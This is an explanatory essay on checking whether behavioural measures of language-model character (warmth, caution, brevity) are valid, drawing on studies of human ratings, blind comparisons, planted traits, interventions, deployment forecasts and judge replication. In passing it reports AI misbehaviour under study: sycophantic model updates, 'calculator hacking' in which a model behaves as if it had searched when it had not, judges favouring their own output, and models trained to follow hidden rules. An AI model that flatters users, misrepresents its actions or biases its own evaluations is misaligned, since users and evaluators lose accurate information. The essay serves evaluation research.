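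In *Examining Human-Like Behaviors in LLMs*, Kim, Bowler and Gatys separated the question of whether a behaviour is present from the question of what people think of it. They generated 21,000 conversations between four models and a simulated user, and used three judge models to check for 14 behaviours, such as showing empathy, claiming to have feelings or refusing a request. Employees of a US technology company then labelled the same behaviours in 1,077 single exchanges, with three people labelling each exchange, and rated how appropriate each behaviour was and how helpful the reply was.

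The labels from people and judges overlapped well, with an average F1 score of .80. The score was at least .90 for refusals and admitting limitations, but .70 or lower for claims of personhood, references to memory and the model presenting itself as relatable.

Kim and colleagues also compared the models using only the human labels, and the main differences between models remained. This check comes closer to validating a profile than a correlation across single replies does, because it tests the comparison between models directly. However, people labelled one exchange at a time, so it does not show what they would have said about a model after weeks of use.

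Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both showed markedly more empathy than the two OpenAI models in the comparison, and Sonnet 4.6 was the most curious about the user. Kim and colleagues work at Apple and used judges from OpenAI, so Anthropic's staff and a Claude judge can't have produced this result. It supports the description of Sonnet 4.6 as warm, but only in comparison with other companies' models and with simulated users. Anthropic's study also scored Sonnet 4.6 as warmer than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which this result can't confirm.

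People found empathy appropriate and tended to rate empathetic replies as more helpful, but they objected when a model claimed to have feelings or to want a relationship with the user. A user might therefore describe a model that shows empathy and also makes such claims as either warm or false. The judge's labels could be correct in either case, so comparing them with that user's opinion would reveal more about the user's taste than about the labels' accuracy.

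### Where people and judges agree

Agreement is strongest for caution. When Contreras used only the 300 replies that people had rated, people's guardedness ratings correlated with the judges' at .60 for single replies and .78 for the models' averages. Averages usually agree better because some of the noise cancels out. Kim and colleagues' high scores for refusals and admitted limitations fit this result. Both behaviours usually appear in explicit sentences that a reader can point to.

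Deference had the lowest agreement in Contreras's study, at .14 for single replies and .38 for averages. The three judges also agreed least with one another about it, so they may have had different ideas of what counts as deferential. Boldness was unusual in having low agreement on single replies but a correlation of .57 for averages. All these figures are probably somewhat too high, because Contreras chose replies that covered a wide range of the judges' scores.

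The evidence on warmth is only indirect. People and judges agreed at .59 on responsiveness, which combines rapport with the structure and adaptability of the answers. Kim and colleagues measured empathy by itself, but a model can express sympathy in every reply without seeming warm. The evidence on candour is similarly indirect, because Petrova and Burden tested honesty in 217 scenarios but had people check only 50 conversations across all their categories.

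In these studies, strangers rated individual replies or short exchanges, and researchers averaged the ratings. Nobody asked people who had used several of the models to rate each one as a whole, as users and staff do informally. The averaged ratings might agree with those informal impressions, but these studies did not compare them.

The comparisons also cover larger differences than the ones Anthropic reported. Contreras's 25 models came from 17 developers, and some of the models differ greatly. A judge that can tell Llama 4 Maverick from Claude Opus 4.6 may fail to tell Opus 4.6 from Sonnet 4.6, whose warmth scores differ by only 0.27 standard deviations. Even with 25 models, Contreras could not establish whether the correlation of .40 for verbosity was real. He estimates that a researcher would need about 50 models to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming a correlation of that size.

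## How can impressions be collected so that agreement is informative?

Researchers can make impressions better evidence by asking people who have used several models to rate all of them on the same traits before anyone sees the models' scores.

### Planning the comparison

The researchers start by writing down the profile they expect and which results would count against it. The wording has to be exact, because a prediction that Opus 4.6 would fall on the Brevity side would have come true, while a prediction that it would score furthest toward Brevity would have failed. Both would have been reasonable beforehand, but nobody can choose fairly between them after seeing the results. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends publicly registering such decisions and the rule for when to stop collecting data.

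Raters should judge the models before anyone publishes a profile of them, and should judge them all during the same period. People's standards for language models have risen over time, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), so a model rated in January might otherwise look better than an equally good one rated in June. When people label replies to check a model judge, it also helps to finish the labels before setting up the judge. Kim and colleagues did this, so the choice of judge could not influence the labels.

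The questionnaire should define each trait in terms of behaviour. Raters who are asked whether a model is warm can also be asked how often it acknowledges the user's feelings or offers reassurance. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, took this approach with replies by doctors and ChatGPT to 65 medical questions from an online forum. Eleven trained students rated 13 features of the replies, such as validation of the patient's emotions and the impression of being rushed. The students did not know who had written the replies or what the study was for, and their ratings agreed closely.

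However, these features explained only 22 per cent of the variation in other people's empathy ratings of ChatGPT's replies, compared with 62 per cent for the doctors' replies. This may be partly because ChatGPT's replies differed less in rated empathy, leaving less to explain. The list of behaviours may also have missed some of what made a reply feel empathetic, so a researcher should ask for an overall rating of warmth as well.

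Every rater should rate each model they have used on every trait, including traits on which the models are not expected to differ, because ratings of those traits can reveal a halo effect. If raters credit their favourite model with better grammar when all the models write equally correct English, their warmth ratings for that model are probably inflated too.

The raters should have had no part in building the models or the measure. They should also report how much they have used each model and for what, because a model's behaviour can vary with how it is used. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), a model's perceived personality changed with its assigned role and style, even when its personality instructions stayed the same. Kim and colleagues found that models showed empathy more than twice as often when the simulated user was emotionally vulnerable.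 Researchers can then compare ratings from people who used both models for similar things. Raters should also report the version they used, because a model may behave differently in a consumer app than when researchers access it directly.

### Hiding and swapping names

Raters who meet all these conditions may still repeat what they have heard about a model. The simplest remedy is to hide its name. Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, shows visitors two anonymous answers to their prompt and reveals the names only after they vote. The French public service compar:IA does the same. Both sites mainly ask which answer people prefer, but a researcher could use the same method to ask about warmth or caution. The answers should also appear at the same speed, because *Worth the Wait?* (2026) points out that the way an answer is delivered distorts the results when raters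 are meant to judge the text.

Hiding the names shows how people rate the text alone. To learn how much the name adds, researchers can swap the names on some of the replies. In this invented example, people rate warmth from 1 to 7, and each group sees one combination of text and name:

| | Labelled A | Labelled B | Difference due to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies from A | 5.4 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| Replies from B | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
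| Difference due to text | 0.6 | 0.7 | |

With the correct names, model A leads by 5.4 − 4.2 = 1.2 points. On average, the text accounts for (0.6 + 0.7) ÷ 2 = 0.65 points of this lead and the label for (0.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.55. Model A does write warmer replies, but people who know the names see a gap almost twice as large as the text alone would produce.

The split is this simple because the name adds about the same amount to either model's replies. If the name "A" helped only A's own replies, a single average would be misleading, so the researchers should report the effect for each model separately.

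### What studies with hidden or swapped names found

Ruben and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with 1,454 people. Each person read one reply, was told that it came from a doctor or a chatbot, and rated its empathy from 1 to 5.

| | Told it came from a chatbot | Told it came from a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's replies | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Doctors' replies | 2.33 | 2.58 |

ChatGPT's text raised the rating by an average of 1.02 points, and the doctor's label raised it by 0.30. Because the label favoured the doctors, ChatGPT's lead with correct labels was 0.72. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the AI similarly led in compassion by 0.65 points when people did not know the source and by 0.27 when they did. A reputation can therefore hide or exaggerate a real difference, so a valid measure may disagree with people's impressions.

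Labels also affect judgements of literary style. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people chose the AI's version of a passage 47.8 per cent of the time when the labels were correct, but 61.5 per cent when it was labelled as the human version.

All these experiments compared AI with people. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, came closer to swapping the names of two models. They assigned each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models, and first showed them a web page describing either that model or a stronger or weaker one from the same family. The participants then used the model to generate an image, write a job application message and invent funny acronyms.

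People rated the intelligence of the model they were about to use at 5.46 out of 7 on average if they had read about a stronger model, and at 4.79 if they had read about a weaker one. The gap narrowed after they used the model but did not close. The remaining gap probably understates the description's influence, because the people who expected a stronger model had, on average, used weaker models than the other group.

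The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work, and that quality did not predict how people's opinions of the model changed. Their opinions improved when the model exceeded their expectations or when they became more confident in working with it. However, noisy grades could have hidden a real link between quality and opinion. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades correlated at only about .30 with those of human graders, who agreed with one another no better.

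The experiment changed the scores shown for each model's reasoning, speed and creativity as well as its name, and people rated usefulness and intelligence rather than warmth. It still supports the researchers' recommendation to hide the model's identity or, if that is impossible, to ask people what they expect before they use the model.

Some labels change what people think of a model without changing how much it influences them. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 American adults debate GPT-4o, presented as either an American model, "DiscoveryAI", or a Chinese one, "ZhengheAI". Before the debate, people trusted the supposedly Chinese model's intentions and integrity less, but it changed their views just as much. Both names were invented, so the experiment could not test the effect of an established reputation. *Warning labels shift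 perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result from 2,610 people who all used the same flattering model. Researchers who collect impressions therefore have more reason to worry about labels than those who measure a model's influence on people.

Model judges can also be influenced by the name of the model said to have written a text. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged 30 blog posts that the three models had written. Claude picked its own posts as the best 60 per cent of the time when they were correctly labelled, but only 18 per cent of the time when they were labelled as Gemini's. Ratings of particular qualities changed by 12 percentage points at most, and ratings of conciseness hardly changed. These smaller changes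 are another reason to ask about specific behaviours, although the posts covered only ten topics. In Ansari and colleagues' study of medical answers, showing the names had a statistically reliable effect on self-preference in only one of eight judges. Hiding names from a judge takes almost no effort, so researchers may as well do it.

Hiding the models' names can also show that a popular impression was right. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that the new model was stiff and robotic. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations, then paid 490 evaluators to hold 850 conversations about personal and casual topics. In each conversation, the evaluator talked to both models side by side without seeing their names. The evaluators noticed sycophancy in 9 per cent of GPT-4o's conversations and 2 per cent of GPT-5's. They thought both models sounded robotic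 more than half the time, but GPT-5 more often.

The evidence for these differences is stronger than the evidence that people preferred GPT-4o. Evaluators chose GPT-4o 48 per cent of the time and GPT-5 43 per cent of the time, and the rest were ties. Surge AI calls this a clear preference, but if people had no preference and the conversations were independent, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 13 per cent of the time.

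Some raters may also have recognised GPT-4o by its frequent emojis. Researchers can check for this by asking raters afterwards to guess which model they used. If the results are the same among raters who guessed wrongly, recognition probably did not cause those results.

### How many raters and how many models?

Before comparing the ratings with a measure, researchers should check whether the raters agree with one another. One way is to compare two random halves of the ratings, as Contreras did. If the halves disagree about which models are warm, no measure can match both well.

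In *Accuracy and empathy of AI-based conversational chatbots*, specialists rated chatbots' answers about jaw disorders, and agreement between their empathy ratings was .62, where 1 is perfect. Results from an automated empathy detector differed from the specialists' ratings on several answers, including one that they rated highly empathetic and the detector scored as having no empathy. Because the specialists agreed only moderately with each other, some of these mismatches may have been their mistakes rather than the detector's.

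Adding raters helps. If any two raters' scores correlate at *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is:

*reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

Raters who correlate at only .30 would have a reliability of .81 in groups of ten.

A claim that a measure tracks warmth across models has to be tested with the model as the unit of analysis, so adding raters can't make up for having too few models. Anthropic's large sample of conversations couldn't either. Lin warns against treating related observations as independent, an error called pseudoreplication, because it makes weak results look statistically significant.

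The number of models needed depends on the correlation *r* that the researchers hope to detect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it is approximately:

*number of models = 3 + (2.8 ÷ z)², where z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))*

For a correlation of .5, *z* is 0.549 and the answer is about 29.

| Correlation to detect | Models needed |
|---|---|
| .3 | 85 |
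| .4 | 47 |
| .5 | 29 |
| .7 | 14 |

Even 29 models may be too few if many are versions of one another, because related models tend to behave alike, so each adds less new information. Lin recommends accounting for such groups in the analysis, but notes that the standard corrections are unreliable when there are few groups.

No company has 29 current models, so a study of this size would have to include models from several developers. Testing a narrower claim, such as that Sonnet 4.6 is warmer than Opus 4.6, requires only those two models and enough replies. If raters saw the gap of 0.27 standard deviations that Anthropic measured, the researchers would need about 215 independent replies from each model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The result would confirm that one difference, but it wouldn't show that the measure ranks other models correctly.

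Noise in the ratings also lowers the correlation, as it did in Contreras's study. If the measure itself has little random error, researchers can correct for this in the same way:

*estimated true correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the ratings)*

Ratings with a reliability of .64 would make a true correlation of .5 appear as .4, so the study would need 47 models instead of 29 to detect it.

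The correction can also make a weak result look impressive. Suppose 29 models give an observed correlation of .45 and the estimated reliability is .25. The corrected correlation is .90, but if the reliability is really .50, it should be only .64. The 95 per cent interval for the observed correlation runs from about .10 to .70. Correcting it with the estimated reliability of .25 gives .20 to 1.40, although no correlation can exceed 1. The correction doesn't reduce the uncertainty, because it adds no information about the models. It also can't remove a bias that the raters share, because a shared bias makes them agree and so raises the estimated reliability. Researchers should report both the original and the corrected figure.

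### Brief ratings and long use

Brief blind ratings are fairly cheap. If each of five people spent three minutes on every reply, rating 30 replies from each of 29 models would take about 218 hours and cost around $2,700 at the $12.50 an hour that Morabito and colleagues paid. Longer conversations cost more. Surge AI's evaluators spent 750 hours on just two models, which would have cost about $9,400 at the same rate.

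A brief rating can't show whether a model's jokes become repetitive or its warnings tiresome, though these may explain much of what regular users say about it. In a diary study, people would use a model for their own work over a week or two, note after each session what it did, and give it an overall rating at the end. They would then do the same with another model, with the order of the models randomised. Writing entries promptly makes people rely less on the few conversations they happen to remember.

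If ten people used each of 29 models for an hour a day over ten days, the study would take 2,900 hours and cost about $36,000. People might also give up on models they disliked, so the final ratings would come mostly from people who liked them. The models' names would be harder to hide for two weeks than for one reply, and the developer might update the model partway through.

Only repeated use can show whether first impressions last. In Morabito and colleagues' experiment, the description affected people's behaviour most during the third task. That task was both the last and the most open-ended, so the researchers could not tell whether the effect depended on the type of task or grew with time.

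A reasonable compromise is to collect brief blind ratings for every model, and diaries for only four or five. If both methods rank those models in the same order, the brief ratings probably capture much of what regular users mean by words such as "warm". If the rankings differ, the diaries can show what the brief ratings missed.

### Studies that are already finished

Anthropic can no longer ask people for their impressions before publishing its profiles, but it or anyone else could search for remarks made before July 2026. The searchers should choose the websites, dates and search terms in advance and use the same ones for every model and trait. Someone who has not seen the profiles should then decide which trait each remark describes and in which direction. The searchers should publish the full count, including remarks that contradict the profiles, and group remarks that merely repeat a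 launch post.

Public complaints are often easy to date. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, complaints filled a ChatGPT forum almost immediately after GPT-5's launch. Some users said the change had disrupted their work, while others missed an older model's personality. Only the second kind of complaint is relevant to warmth, so a simple count would be misleading.

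Other remarks are too vague to use. In *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, a review archived on gwern.net, the reviewer gets "more joy" from Claude Opus 4.6 than from GPT-5.4, but admits to not asking "those questions" very often. Joy could come from warmth, wit or competence. A searcher should count this remark as unclassifiable instead of deciding what it meant after looking at the scores.

Such searches find the opinions of people who felt strongly enough to post them. VentureBeat's *this website lets you blind test gpt 5 vs gpt 4o* describes a similar problem with a public blind test, whose early results came from users who chose to share them on social media. Posts like these can show that an impression existed before a study, but not how common it was.

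Researchers can also collect new blind ratings while the old models remain available. A published profile can't influence raters who don't know which model wrote a reply, but raters who recognise Sonnet 4.6's style may remember that Anthropic called the model warm.

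## Which checks do not rely on impressions?

Researchers can also check a measure without asking what people think of the models. They can deliberately make two models differ and see whether the measure detects the difference, test whether the measure predicts what models will do, or ask an outside group to repeat the comparison with a different judge.

### Planting a known trait

Researchers train or prompt a planted-trait model to show a particular tendency, so they know in advance what a test should find. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used such models to check Anthropic's tool of the same name, which writes and runs behavioural tests.

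A researcher gives Bloom a description of a behaviour, with or without example conversations. A language model works out how the behaviour might appear and writes scenarios that could bring it out. An agent then simulates the user and any software tools in a conversation with the model under test. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

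Gupta and colleagues chose ten quirks, such as flattery and defending the moral worth of objects, and planted each one through a system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation). They usually used Claude Sonnet 4, but used Sonnet 3.7 when Sonnet 4 already had the quirk. For each quirk, Bloom produced 50 conversations with the prompted model and 50 with the ordinary one, and repeated this three times. Neither the judge nor the agent playing the user could see the planted instructions. Bloom separated the two models for nine of the ten quirks, even without example conversations.

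The exception was self-promotion. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the prompted one. The prompt had therefore created no difference for Bloom to detect, but the scores alone would have looked the same if Bloom had been unable to recognise self-promotion.

The nine successes are also limited, because the researchers used the same written description to plant each quirk and to set up its test. A poor description of warmth, such as "using many exclamation marks", could therefore still pass.

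Gupta and colleagues also labelled 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of .86, followed by Sonnet 4.5 at .75. Because the sample was small, the 95 per cent interval for the .86 is wide, from about .74 to .93. The .86 may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by correcting these two models' mistakes.

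A planted trait should also leave unrelated scores alone. The Bloom experiment compared each prompted model with the ordinary one only on its own quirk, so it did not test this. A fuller design would apply every measure to every planted-trait model, as in this invented example, where the figures are changes in standard deviations:

| Planted trait | Warmth score | Brevity score | Caution score |
|---|---|---|---|
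| Warmth | **+1.2** | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Brevity | −0.7 | **+1.1** | −0.2 |
| Caution | −0.1 | −0.6 | **+0.9** |

All three measures detect their own trait, but planting brevity also lowers the warmth score by 0.7. The measure may be scoring replies as colder just because they are short, or the short replies may really be colder. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found real overlaps between traits. Adjusting a model's internal activity to make it less sycophantic also made it much less warm, and the paper notes that cold replies are often naturally shorter.

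Training can have less obvious side effects. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), researchers trained models to name owls as their favourite animal, and some also began naming the acacia as their favourite tree. The acacia preference appeared only in models that had been through an earlier stage of training, which did not produce it alone. A measure that reports a change in an untargeted trait could therefore be right.

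So researchers need to predict which other scores should move, rather than assume that none will. *Steering Geometry* (2026) does this with a psychological theory that arranges human values in a circle. Steering a model towards one value should strengthen the neighbouring values and weaken the opposite ones. The study also accounts for values that rise easily whatever the target. If a caution score rose after every kind of planting, its rise after planting caution would be weak evidence that the planting had worked.

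### Why planted traits may be too easy

A prompt that tells a model to flatter everyone usually produces a much bigger difference than exists between commercial models. In Anthropic's study, for example, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 differ in warmth by only 0.27 standard deviations. A test with 50 conversations per model would detect a difference of that size about 27 per cent of the time, and a test with 150 would detect it about 65 per cent of the time.

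More conversations would not help if the judge were biased. A bias of 0.3 standard deviations could reverse the order of these two models, but it would hardly matter when a planted difference was ten times as large.

Bloom's own results show that a tool can detect a planted quirk without ranking ordinary models consistently. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how much each favoured itself when judging work, then repeated the test with different settings. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the order never changed, the consistency of the rankings was .66 when they varied the number of examples but only .38 when they varied how much reasoning Bloom's own models did. Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias in nearly every version, while the other three changed places.

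The measured gap between the prompted and ordinary models also depended on which agent played the user. For a quirk that made the model increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, the gap was about 1 point when GPT-5 played the user and about 6 points with the other agents. Some conversations give a trait little chance to appear, so even a perfect judge would miss it.

Training a trait into a model can damage the model in ways that make it easier to identify. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden rules. The models scored 85.7 per cent as well as the original model on a test of general chat quality, but only 46.7 per cent on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked, where 100 per cent would mean that a judge could not tell their reasoning from the original's. In another collection,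 two models showed their planted behaviour equally often (71 per cent of the time), but one kept repeating itself in ordinary conversation.

Wang and colleagues were concerned with methods that examine a model's internals, but judges of behaviour could have a similar problem. A judge might give a damaged model an extreme score because its replies are strange. The researchers recommend training on pairs of better and worse answers, which kept the model closer to the original than training on model answers alone. They also check that the trait does not appear when its trigger is absent.

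Real product changes are milder test cases. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 should score higher for sycophancy than the previous version. A brevity score for Claude Code's final replies should have risen when Anthropic limited their length and fallen when it removed the limit. A developer with the old conversations could check this without planting a behaviour.

### Changing a model by degrees

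An intervention test changes a model and checks whether its score moves as predicted. Anthropic proposes testing its value axes this way, by adjusting either character training or the system prompt. It had apparently not published a result by early October 2026.

The closest published test uses a different measure of values. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), researchers gave models a dilemma in neutral wording, then with arguments for one side, then with arguments for the other. The targeted value's score moved in the expected direction in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. When the researchers told a model outright to follow a value, that value became its strongest in all 20 combinations they tried, including those with values the models had initially disfavoured, such as power and hedonism.

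These results suggest that the measure responds to what models write. But the prompts supplied arguments for the value, so a model could have raised its score just by repeating them. Because the scores changed so easily, any profile taken without a system prompt may not describe a product that uses one.

Researchers can make the test harder by changing the trait in steps. Suppose they write four system prompts that ask for increasing warmth. A measure that ignored warmth would put the four sets of replies in the right order only one time in 24, or about 4 per cent of the time, compared with half the time for two prompts. For a trait planted by training, Wang and colleagues describe a way to mix the trained model with the original:

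*new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights*

The weights are the numbers that determine how a model responds. Setting *q* to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the fully trained one. Wang and colleagues use values in between to keep the trait while undoing some of the damage. A series of such models would also provide small differences in the trait, in a known order. The trait may not grow in proportion to *q*, so researchers should predict the order of the scores and not their exact size.

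Even a perfect order can mislead, because a model that is told to be warmer may also use more exclamation marks. The solution is to make the two explanations predict opposite results:

| Instruction | Score if the measure tracks warmth | Score if it counts exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Be kind and encouraging, without exclamation marks | Rises | Falls |
| Be curt, with plenty of exclamation marks | Falls | Rises |

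The same method works for reply length. A test of warmth doesn't rely on what people already think of the models, but it still needs some human judgement, because somebody has to confirm that the replies to the first instruction are kind.

Researchers can also intervene inside a model. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* compared a model's neural activity in replies that showed a trait with its activity in replies that did not, and used the difference as a vector for that trait. Injecting the sycophancy vector made the model flatter the user. The researchers did this to check the vectors, but the same technique could test a behavioural score without hinting at the trait in the prompt.

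### Forecasting what models will do

A profile should also help predict something nobody has measured yet. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this kind of forecast at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. A grader counted how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used these rates to forecast how often each kind would occur after release.

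The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were fixed before the actual rates were examined, although the method had been improved after the model's release. The forecasts were compared with two baselines. One assumed no change from the previous model, and the other used OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of prompts that had caused trouble before.

The simulation gave better estimates than the existing tests for six of the nine categories that both covered. It was more accurate than assuming no change in only 11 of 20 categories, and no more accurate on average. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate than that assumption in eight. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was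 35.2.

The method would have looked much better without the baselines. Forecast and actual rates correlated at .91 on a logarithmic scale across three model releases, but assuming no change would probably have produced a high correlation too, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others.

The study also used the same grader before and after release. If the grader mistook harmless replies for deception, it would do so both times, and the forecast could still come true. The results therefore support the method of sampling conversations more than they support the grader. To validate a behavioural score, researchers need an outcome that the grader did not produce.

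Suppose a researcher uses caution scores to forecast the number of user complaints about needless warnings per 10,000 conversations for five new models. Data from older models show how this rate usually rises with caution, with reply length and within each model family.

| New model | Actual | Forecast from caution score | Forecast from reply length | Forecast from model family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
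| P | 12 | 15 | 20 | 14 |
| Q | 30 | 26 | 28 | 22 |
| R | 18 | 20 | 27 | 21 |
| S | 45 | 38 | 33 | 36 |
| T | 25 | 24 | 18 | 28 |
| Average error | | 3.4 | 7.6 | 5.0 |

The caution score cuts the average error by 55 per cent compared with reply length, and by 32 per cent compared with model family. It comes closer than the family forecast for four of the five models, but a forecast that was no better would do at least that well 19 per cent of the time. The researcher would need more models to be confident that the score beats the family forecast. The researcher could also combine length and family in one forecast and see whether adding the caution score improves it.

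Complaints are a useful outcome because companies care about them, but a model's reputation can influence them. Counting how often each model refuses a fixed set of harmless requests would avoid this problem.

### Repeating the comparison with another judge

Outside researchers who rerun the same code on the same labels can find only calculation mistakes. If they also change the judge, they can find out whether the ranking depended on it. This check can be inexpensive. The judging in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a preregistered study of public conversations, cost about $157, and the ranking sometimes changed when the judge did.

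Large differences usually remain when a different judge scores the replies. In *Behavioral Couplings*, two further judges rescored 4,800 stored replies. Both found that the untargeted behaviour never appeared after either stage of training alone, but appeared in 25 to 93 per cent of replies after the two stages combined. In *AnthroDial* (2026), which scores how humanlike models are in conversation, human annotators and two model judges agreed on which of six models came first, fifth and last in everyday chat. They disagreed about the other three, whose scores were close. Anthropic's three models also have close scores, so a replication with a different judge would be especially informative.

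A second judge can also test whether the first favours its own output. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) used GPT-4o to judge interpersonal advice from several models, including GPT-4o itself, then repeated part of the analysis with Claude Sonnet 5. For GPT-4o's own advice, the judges agreed on the direction of 12 of 13 effects, so favouritism probably did not produce most of them.

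Comparing developers fairly requires giving every model the same requests. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* with five models from Anthropic, five from OpenAI and one each from Google and xAI. They took pairs of values from the list of 3,307 in *Values in the Wild* and generated more than 300,000 requests in which the two values conflicted. One request is about whether an internet company should charge less in poor rural areas, which sets social equity against business effectiveness. For each request, Claude Opus 4 described seven possible kinds of answer, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). A judge then matched each model's reply to one of them.

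In more than 220,000 scenarios, at least two models differed substantially. Claude models emphasized ethical responsibility more, and OpenAI's emphasized efficiency more. Differences in what users ask can't explain this pattern, because all twelve models answered the same requests. But the researchers looked for such patterns in the scenarios where models disagreed most, so the differences would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The study included only one model each from Google and xAI, so it can't show whether those models' behaviour is typical of their developers.

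Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their list of values came from Claude's conversations and that they mainly used Claude models as judges. They separately had three companies' models judge whether 5,000 replies from OpenAI models followed OpenAI's published rules. Claude Sonnet 4 found a problem with 48.1 per cent of the replies, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5 per cent and OpenAI's o3 with 35.5 per cent. Many disagreements were about how to interpret a rule. For instance, o3 accepted an outline for a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change because it contained no false statements, but Claude judged the omission of established science to be inaccurate. A replication that uses another judge should therefore also report which definitions the judges interpreted differently.

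### Which check rules out the most?

The table ranks the checks by how well they exclude other explanations for a score.

| Rank | Check | What a pass makes unlikely | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intervention that sets the trait against a rival, such as length | The score follows that rival | It follows another rival that nobody tested |
| 2 | Forecast of an independent outcome that beats simple baselines | The score only reflects length or model family | It predicts the outcome for a reason other than the trait |
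| 3 | Outside replication with another judge and definition | One judge's bias or the developer's choices produced the ranking | The judges share a bias |
| 4 | Planted trait compared with an ordinary model | The measure can't detect the trait at all | It is too crude or biased for natural differences |

The intervention ranks first because it can distinguish between two explanations that fit the same scores. The planted-trait test ranks last, but researchers should run it early because it takes few resources and a measure that fails it is unlikely to pass the others. The ranking also depends on the purpose. A company that only wants to anticipate complaints should care most about the forecast, even if nobody knows exactly why the score predicts them.

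### When only the developer holds the conversations

Outsiders can run planted-trait and intervention tests without private data. They can give a commercial model different system prompts, generate their own conversations and apply the developer's labelling instructions, if these are public. Usually only the developer can change a commercial model's training, but outsiders can train models whose weights are freely available.

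Forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when the simulation used recent private conversations, and were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9 per cent of the time. An outsider could have made these forecasts, but only OpenAI had the actual rates needed to check them.

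Outsiders need some access to the conversations to repeat the original analysis. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. The groups wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the groups received only categories and totals. Anthropic could review the work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that might help people misuse Claude, but it had no other say over the findings.

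An outside group could use this arrangement to write its own definition of warmth and see whether Sonnet 4.6 still came first. It could not change the judge, because Claude answered all the questions, and it could not read the conversations to look for mistakes. The groups tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's conversations. Anthropic removed the results of one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had misled Claude.

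The tool's accuracy is also less certain for character than for topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that an earlier check, which covered only topics, found that about 3 per cent of conversations did not clearly fit their category. The appendix warns against citing that check for questions about the model's behaviour or the user's feelings. It also warns that Claude will find a fault in every conversation if a question requires one. Anthropic's value labels should be less prone to this problem, since the labeller could mark a value as absent.

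Early results from two of the groups show why outcomes should be measured independently of the model. The Oxford group found that users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm. But Claude judged both its own warmth and the users' mood from the same text, so a halo effect could have produced some of the link. METR had Claude estimate how long tasks would take without AI, and compared its estimates with the times developers had taken in an earlier study. The two were correlated, and because the recorded times did not come from Claude, this is better evidence that the estimates are informative.

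Anthropic could allow a stricter replication without releasing private conversations. An outside group could choose a freely available model as the judge, and Anthropic could run it on its own servers and return only the average score for each Claude model. The group could also write test conversations with known traits for Anthropic's tool to label. Because these conversations would contain no private data, the group could inspect every label. The group would still have to trust Anthropic, or an independent auditor, to confirm that the company ran the agreed analysis on the agreed sample.
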